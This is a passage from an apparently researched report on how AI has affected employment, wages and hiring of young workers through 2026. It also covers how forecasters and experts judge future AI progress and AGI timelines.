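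If every project in the Remote Labor Index had 20 equally difficult steps, scores of 2.5%, 15.8% and 41.3% would mean that AI completed each step correctly about 83%, 91% and 96% of the time. The error rate per step would have roughly halved twice, from 17% to 9% and then to 4%. Another halving would raise the automation rate to about 65%. Nobody has counted the steps, but this illustration shows that the share of finished projects can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the underlying technology.

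In this simple model, longer projects should fail more often because they have more steps, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall as the time a professional needed went up. METR's time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder for AI, therefore describe this kind of work poorly. Many projects may fail because AI lacks one particular ability rather than because small mistakes accumulate. In July, for example, models still couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, although a professional can do either quickly. They could finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

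If a model lacks an ability that a project requires, more attempts or more careful checking won't help much. Once a new model has that ability, many projects that failed for lack of it could start to pass at the same time. People whose occupation is protected by one such gap might see AI fail at their work for years and then have very little warning before it succeeds.

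## What has happened to workers so far

By November 2026, AI could complete about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but few employers had replaced large numbers of staff with it. The clearest change is that young people have found it harder to get jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI, because interest rates rose and technology firms cut hiring the same year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

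### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, as rated by Eloundou and colleagues, and compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

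Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89/110 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Someone who gives up on a marketing job and becomes a care worker also widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed jobs and raising it in the others.

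Older workers did much better. Employment among people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample, so there is no sign of widespread displacement.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, became known for a relative decline of 13%. That figure can't be compared directly with the 19%, because only the 13% adjusts for shocks that hit a whole firm at once. Measured in the same way as the 19%, the relative decline was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the next 11 months.

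This gap opened mostly because firms hired fewer young people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs has fallen at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of Californian unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

The declines were also concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to measure how often people in each occupation hand over a task entirely. In occupations one standard deviation above the average on this measure, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. Where people mostly worked through tasks with Claude, there was no such decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.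 One possible reason is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate can offer, and worse at what they learn from years of practice.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other rival causes

Critics of the 2025 version quickly offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and a firm that stops expanding usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have had too many people.

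Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways but differed in exposure to AI. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed.

| What the comparison allows for | How | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All occupations | 18 points |
| Interest rates | Occupations about equally sensitive to rates | 18 points |
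| Technology over-hiring | Leaves out computer occupations, or technology firms | 18 points or slightly less |
| Remote work | Occupations with similar shares of remote job adverts | 15 points |
| Education | Occupations with similar shares of graduates | 9 points |
| Interest rates, remote work and education | All three together | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates seem to explain little, partly because some of the most rate-sensitive occupations, such as construction, have low exposure to AI. But the measure of rate sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how badly higher rates hurt software firms.

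The timing also counts against over-hiring as a full explanation. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall could be a correction reversing pandemic over-hiring, but that correction was complete by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

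Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Occupations exposed to AI employ far more graduates, and school closures in the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. If that is why firms hire fewer of them, the better estimate is 9 points, which comes from comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates. However, AI may be replacing the knowledge that universities teach. In that case, the comparison removes part of AI's effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. The data are consistent with both explanations.

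Hiring has also been weak across the economy. This hurts young people most, because graduates have to find a job while older workers can stay in theirs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, so the late start of graduates' careers can't be the whole explanation.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the uncertainty range includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) but disagree on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference. The 19% figure therefore seems fair for young office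 workers at larger firms, but it probably overstates the effect on young Americans in general.

### Danish firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't

Comparing occupations can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring were the ones using AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) could check this in Denmark by linking survey answers to government records of jobs, hours and pay up to December 2024. The survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and journalism.

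Humlum and Vestergaard compared how adopters' outcomes changed with how non-adopters' outcomes changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing only current pay would have been misleading. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. The change since then was close to zero. They could rule out average effects on pay or hours of more than 2% in either direction.

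Young people's employment fell in several of these occupations in Denmark too. Early-career workers' share of employment in the sample, about 8%, fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The largest extra fall at those workplaces consistent with the data was a third of a point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so this encouragement could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), or less than a quarter of the decline.

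This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early decline. But a firm that hasn't adopted AI might still stop hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to do the work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause, and their comparison would not count them as an effect of AI. The data also end in 2024, when the best models had time horizons of under two hours. Most of the American gap had opened by then, though, so the difference in dates can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ.

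Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not identify which firms in their data used AI, so they grouped states by how much people there used Claude. Employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use, and the decline was smallest where use was lowest. This pattern is consistent with AI reducing employment, but the states with high Claude use may also be those where technology firms had hired too many people.

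The Danish study did find changes inside firms. Where an employer encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff, 28% of workers used them daily. At workplaces with an initiative of this kind, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who switched had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes, but they were too few to change the average. People who change jobs often get a raise anyway, so AI may explain only part of the difference.

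### Finding work takes longer

American unemployment data also suggest that the difficulty is in getting hired. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations weren't losing their jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones.

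Unemployment can rise without more layoffs if unemployed people take longer to find work. If a share s of workers lose or leave their jobs each month, and a share f of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at s/(s + f). With s at 1% and f at 25%, it is 3.8%. If f falls to 20%, so the average search takes five months instead of four, unemployment rises to 4.8%.

AI has affected overall unemployment only slightly so far, according to Atkinson and Yamco (2026). In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, they found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers.

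Two September 2026 studies of new graduates seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by what they studied. For those with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to look for a jump in unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, but this broader measure showed no significant rise either.

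Both results could be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, so the results for nurses and teachers may hide a problem among computer scientists. Their measure also counts a computer scientist who takes a job in a shop as employed, while the Census Bureau's paper would record the lower pay. A monthly survey includes few new graduates, which makes a modest rise hard to detect.

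Evidence from other countries is also mixed. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure, which points to a generally weak market. The French result is harder to explain that way, because a general slowdown alone would not reduce hiring more in exposed occupations.

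### Pay

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis reports that employment in American computer systems design had fallen 5% since late 2022, but average weekly wages had risen 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. If AI were simply replacing people, pay should have fallen too. Across 205 occupations, Davis found no relationship between exposure to AI and wage growth.

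Davis then separated occupations by their experience premium, which is the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds beginners' pay. The premium is under 10% for fast-food cooks and over 100% for lawyers. Among occupations with no premium, wages grew 0.28 percentage points a year more slowly in those one standard deviation more exposed to AI than average. Among occupations with some of the highest premiums, the same extra exposure went with wage growth about 0.2 points faster. These effects are small, but they fit the idea that AI substitutes for beginners and complements experienced staff.

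Average wages can also rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a firm employs three juniors on $60,000 and seven seniors on $120,000. If one junior leaves and the firm doesn't hire another, average pay rises from $102,000 to about $107,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided this problem by following people who stayed at the same firm. Their base pay, adjusted for inflation, grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Among young recruits, starting pay had no clear link to exposure. The data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a great deal in technology and finance.

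*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Edlich and Slok used Anthropic's data on 321 occupations and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the most exposed occupations, with no detectable change in employment. They think employers are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. But they found the largest effect, 24.3%, among service workers, and none among top earners. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, so the end of those shortages may explain part of the result.

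### Unemployment, layoffs and what companies say about them

The American labour market as a whole looks weak but not in crisis. Employers added 29,000 jobs in September 2026, when unemployment was 4.2%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, yet unemployment was lower, at 4.0%. Unemployment can fall while jobs disappear if fewer people are looking for work, so a low rate doesn't prove that jobs are easy to find.

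The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for AI's effects in the mix of occupations. As Brookings explained in 2025, if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in the most exposed occupations should shrink. One way to measure such change is an index that adds up how much each occupation's share of employment has moved, then divides by two. If office clerks fall from 10% of workers to 8% and carers rise from 10% to 12%, the index is 2%, meaning that 2% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

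EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October 2026 update found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that the mix of occupations had shifted with AI's arrival. This is good evidence against large-scale displacement, but such a measure can easily miss what the payroll data show. If accounting firms hire fewer 23-year-olds but keep more 45-year-olds, accountants' share of employment doesn't change. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the workers in the ADP data, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

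Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers have typically laid off or dismissed around 1.7 million people a month in recent years. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than its earlier trend would imply. These jobs outnumber the attributed layoffs, but they are little help to laid-off workers who lack the skills for them, such as a graphic designer with no training as an electrician.

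Such attributions are weak evidence because they can overstate or understate AI's role. Job cuts sound better to investors when an executive blames AI rather than falling sales. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, observed in June 2026 that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. A company might also cut staff to pay for AI, even though AI can't yet do their work. Other firms may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. Layoff counts also leave out jobs that firms never advertised, which seem to account for most of the change. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, human resources executives describe avoiding new hires and merging roles.

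SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion they thought was related to it. Three percent of some 160 million American workers would be nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. But only about 38 people in the sample reported losing a job to AI, and someone who has been dismissed may not know the real reason. The true number could be anywhere between Goldman's count and 5 million.

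### Productivity and financial returns

If AI has made workers much more productive, firms could produce more or employ fewer people. Experiments on single tasks show large gains. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks about 40% faster. But few firms report gains of that size. Genre and Parpais (2026) asked roughly 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees about generative AI in the spring of 2026. About two-thirds were using it, and only 31% of those had already seen productivity gains, which is roughly one in five of all the firms surveyed. Firms mainly used it in support functions and expected larger gains over the next three years.

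*The GenAI Divide* (2025), by the Project NANDA group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported the most widely quoted pessimistic figure, that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The group relied on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 leaders and a review of public announcements. A project that saved staff time without measurably affecting profit could count as a failure, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the tools help people work.

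Danish workers' accounts suggest why time savings may not appear in profits. At the workplaces that did most to support chatbot use, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. If each saved one hour of a 7.4-hour day, the total would be about 2.6% of the staff's time. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. A firm would get a little more done, but would struggle to tell the gain from an ordinary good year. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to the early years of computers, when firms spent heavily on training and reorganisation before they saw results.

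Workers may also overestimate how much time they save, as METR's first group of developers did. However, customers' spending on AI has grown too fast to dismiss the tools as useless. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew twelvefold in a year. Such growth shows that buyers expect benefits, but not how many have received them.

Productivity gains are easiest to see in computer programming. INSEE (2026), France's statistics office, found that employment in programming had fallen over the previous two years in both France and the United States, while value added (the industry's output minus what it buys from others) was rising. Fewer people were producing more, as one would expect if AI were replacing some of their work and demand weren't growing fast enough to make up for it.

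There are also more possible explanations besides AI for the decline in programming than for changes in most other industries. From 2022 until Congress changed the law in 2025, American firms could not immediately deduct the full cost of software development, which may have discouraged hiring. Higher interest rates and over-hiring also affected the industry. By leaving out technology firms, Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that these factors don't explain the gap in other industries, but this test can't show what caused the decline in programming.

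### Freelancers and radiologists

Freelancers can lose work to AI much sooner than employees, because a client only has to stop posting jobs. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the freelance marketplace Upwork after ChatGPT came out. Freelancers in the most affected fields, such as writing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month than others and earned about 5% less. Unlike the pattern among employees, experienced freelancers with good ratings did no better.

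In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), Ole Teutloff and colleagues sorted job adverts on a large freelance platform into 116 groups of skills. Demand for skills that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below the level that earlier trends implied, with the sharpest decline in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. These changes are much larger than any in the Danish employment records. Some clients may have moved to other platforms, but AI can also replace people most easily in short, self-contained projects.

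Both studies describe the effects of models far weaker than those that now pass two-fifths of the Remote Labor Index, which consists mostly of past Upwork projects. If clients respond to the newer models as quickly as they did in 2023, freelance platforms should be among the first places to show the effects.

Radiologists have had the opposite experience. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years. Deena Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than in 2015. By then, regulators had approved hundreds of AI tools for reading scans.

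Mousa gives several reasons. The tools often did worse in new hospitals than in tests, and regulators and insurers were reluctant to let them work alone. One study found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and much of the rest on patients, colleagues and supervision. The bottleneck formula implies that an AI that read every scan perfectly and instantly would make such a radiologist at most 1.6 times as fast. When scans became quicker and cheaper in the past, doctors ordered more of them.

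Hinton's mistake is a good warning against predicting the end of a profession from a machine's skill at one task. It is less reassuring for occupations without radiology's protections. A translator of product manuals, for example, has no licence, sees no patients and usually does not decide how much text a client needs.

### Early displacement or ordinary adjustment

Most of the evidence is consistent with firms hiring fewer beginners for work exposed to AI but keeping their existing staff. This could be the start of displacement. Leaving a vacancy unfilled is cheaper and less unpleasant than dismissing someone, so firms might reduce hiring before they dismiss anyone.

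A workforce can shrink a lot this way. Suppose a firm employs 100 people, a tenth of its staff leave every year, and it has been hiring ten beginners a year to replace them. If it now hires only five a year, it will have about 80 employees after five years without laying anyone off. In any single year, the change would be easy to mistake for cautious hiring.

The same evidence also fits an ordinary adjustment. Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work may have caused much of the decline, or firms may be waiting to see which tasks AI can do before deciding what kind of beginners to hire. Hiring would then recover, perhaps for different jobs. The Danish results support this view for the period up to 2024. The American gap kept growing through mid-2026, which makes a temporary shock less likely but doesn't show that AI is responsible.

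Even a temporary fall in hiring could have lasting effects, because people gain experience by doing beginners' work. Davis thinks firms can't go without hiring beginners indefinitely, because they would eventually run short of senior staff. The shortage would give them a reason to start hiring beginners again, unless AI could do the senior work by then.

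## What probabilities forecasters give

The labour-market evidence fits both early displacement and an ordinary adjustment, so anyone planning for 2030 or 2050 has to rely heavily on judgement. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey of such judgements, questioning 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most results combine the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts".

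The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the economists and AI experts invited finished it. Only two of the economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, which made little difference, but reweighting by these traits can't correct for people with strong views on AI being more willing to take part.

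### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Respondents assigned probabilities, totalling 100%, to three scenarios for what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030. A capability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, and it counts even if law or custom keeps firms from using it.

| Scenario | Freelance software work | Robots | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
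|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the jobs that take a person a day | Can unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses every freelance engineer | Can help in any home or factory | 14% | 13% | 18% |

AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 62%, close to the economists' 61%. Forecasts varied much more within groups than between them. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

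### Growth and participation in work

The economists expected large improvements in AI but an economy much like today's, as their median forecasts show.

| | 2025 or latest | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour-force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
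| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It matters more here than unemployment, which leaves out people who have given up looking. The economists expected unemployment to reach only 6% even with rapid progress. Participation would fall even if AI had little effect, because the population is ageing. The economists expected it to be 59.2% in 2050 under slow progress and a further 4.2 percentage points lower under rapid progress, a difference of roughly 11 million people out of about 270 million American adults.

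The last row of the table helps explain why the growth forecasts are modest. Even if AI could outperform people at most cognitive work by 2030, the economists thought workers would use it in only about a quarter of their hours. They most often gave slow diffusion as the reason, and many cited electrification, as Narayanan does. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and falling immigration.

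AI experts expected faster growth if AI progressed rapidly, at 5.3% a year in 2050, but no group's median came near the 30% that some writers on AI consider possible. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

The medians also don't show how unsure people were. According to the summary by Karger and colleagues, the economists' 80% range for labour-force participation in 2050 after rapid AI progress was 45.5% to 61%. The low end would mean about 45 million fewer Americans in the labour force than at today's rate, while the change at the high end would be hard to distinguish from the effect of an ageing population.

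### What the economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues used the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they are spread, to find out where the disagreement comes from. If Y is economic growth and S is the scenario, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread of growth within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. Each term splits into how unsure individual economists are and how much they disagree. The shares for growth in 2030 are as follows.

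| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about what AI would do to growth therefore matters about 50 times as much as disagreement about how capable it will be. An economist fairly sceptical of rapid progress gives it a 7% chance, and a fairly confident one gives it 20%. Rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, so this difference changes their overall growth forecasts by only about 0.13 points. When economists all assume the same moderate progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still runs from 2.2% to 3.0%.

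The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Daron Acemoglu, for example, expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but he assumes much weaker AI than economists who write about explosive growth.

The survey's method somewhat favours the first answer. It treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so disagreement over which of them is coming counts as disagreement about economics. This probably doesn't reverse the result, because raising the probability of slow progress from 17% to 60% changes expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A more serious problem is that two people can both assume "rapid" progress and imagine very different systems. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and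 also that their sample may leave out people in the industry with the most extreme expectations. Cunningham could therefore be right about the public argument between AI companies and economists, even if the disagreement among economists is mostly about economics.

### The question that did not ask for a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the Karger survey, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress by 2030 and 28% for slow progress. These figures were not probabilities, although they look much more optimistic about AI than the economists' 14% and 39%.

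The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of AI. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that this is a different question. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability p, and expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share b if it doesn't. The expert should then predict a share of

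p × a + (1 − p) × b

With p at 23%, a at 90% and b at 20%, the answer is 36%. With the same a and b, an expert who predicted 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If b were 5%, that chance would be about 21%. Nobody asked the experts for a or b, so p can't be calculated from their answers.

Many of them may have simply given their own probability, which would make the published figures roughly right by accident. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected the report's wording but defended asking about a future vote, because it can score such a prediction even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. titotal accepted that a survey needs some questions of this kind and did not claim that the error undermined the rest of the report.

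Karger and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that a panel would judge each scenario to be the best match for AI progress. If respondents expected the panel to be wrong one time in ten, a stated 14% for rapid progress would correspond to a real belief of about 5%. Most respondents probably ignored the panel and answered about AI itself, in which case 14% was their real belief.

### No option for a stall

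None of the three scenarios describes a plateau, so any probability that AI stops improving has to go on "slow", together with the probability of steady but unspectacular progress. The economists' 39% for "slow" combines the two, so their probability of a stall could be anything from near zero to most of that figure.

A critic who commented on titotal's post argued that the slow scenario was so optimistic that it would pull people's answers upwards, and put the chance of AI reaching the scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 below one in a thousand. That now looks badly wrong for work on a computer. The scenario has AI completing half of all day-long freelance jobs. In late 2026 leading models have a 50% time horizon of about a working week on METR's software tasks. Freelance jobs are messier than those tasks, but Fable 5.2 passed 41% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which typically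 take a person more than a day. In the slow scenario people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs, which is no longer true in mathematics.

The scenario's robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help. The critic pointed out that forecasters on the site Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, although that is a somewhat higher standard than the scenario's.

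AI has therefore met parts of the "slow" description four years early, while other parts may still be years away. The scenarios are also a poor guide to a plateau that starts now, because even if models stopped improving tomorrow, their computer skills in 2030 would be between "slow" and "moderate".

### Dates for general AI

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked when AGI would exist. To qualify, a commercial system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would agree, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance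 by 2039.

The headline date of 2050 excludes the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. With that chance included, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, with an even chance only by the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they treat the medians as one person's beliefs.

Company leaders give much earlier dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI, by which he meant a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). They can see unreleased models that most of the panel can't, but they also run a company that benefits when investors and recruits believe AGI is close.

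Some of the gap comes from what people are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasting methods for RAND, an American research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. Its clearest example of this effect is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The respondents' median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

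A machine that is better at every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues take the second question to cover deployment as well as capability, which might explain some of the 69-year difference, but that is a very long time to deploy a machine that is better and cheaper at everything. The researchers surveyed probably hadn't settled on one view of the future that fits both answers.

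| Who | What they were dating | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI, by criteria easier to meet than most | About 2033 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
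| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Each of the methods that Sarma and colleagues reviewed has its own bias. Prediction sites need a verifiable target, so they choose a narrower one, which AI will reach sooner. Surveys of experts may show a "moving horizon", in which respondents put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The evidence for this is thin, but the researchers' estimate of 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, and the LEAP experts' estimate of 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. Models based on computing power depend on assumptions that quickly become outdated. One from 2020 gave a median of about 2050, and later analysts who put newer data into such models got about 2030.

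Forecast dates have moved earlier under nearly every method. The Metaculus median went from about 2070 to 2033 in six years, and AI researchers' estimate of when machines will be better than humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Sarma and colleagues treat this shift across methods as stronger evidence than any one date. But all of these forecasters were reacting to the same new models, so the methods are less independent than they look.

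### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 a tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these predictions with what AI had achieved by mid-2025.

| Result AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
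|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One misjudgement about how fast language models would improve could have produced all four mistakes, so they were not independent. But the misjudgement was large, and it was larger among the people selected for accuracy. Across all 38 questions that had come due, on AI and other subjects, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship with people's views of long-term risk, so it doesn't show whose distant forecasts to trust.

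Forecasters were still too cautious about AI in 2026. When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Only 18 days after the survey opened, METR had reported most of the increase the median expert had expected by the end of the year, though the model must have existed before METR published its score.

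The same experts gave AI an even chance of reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. AI may already have reached this milestone. If 80% horizons were still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons in November, a 50% horizon of a working week would imply an 80% horizon of about eight hours.

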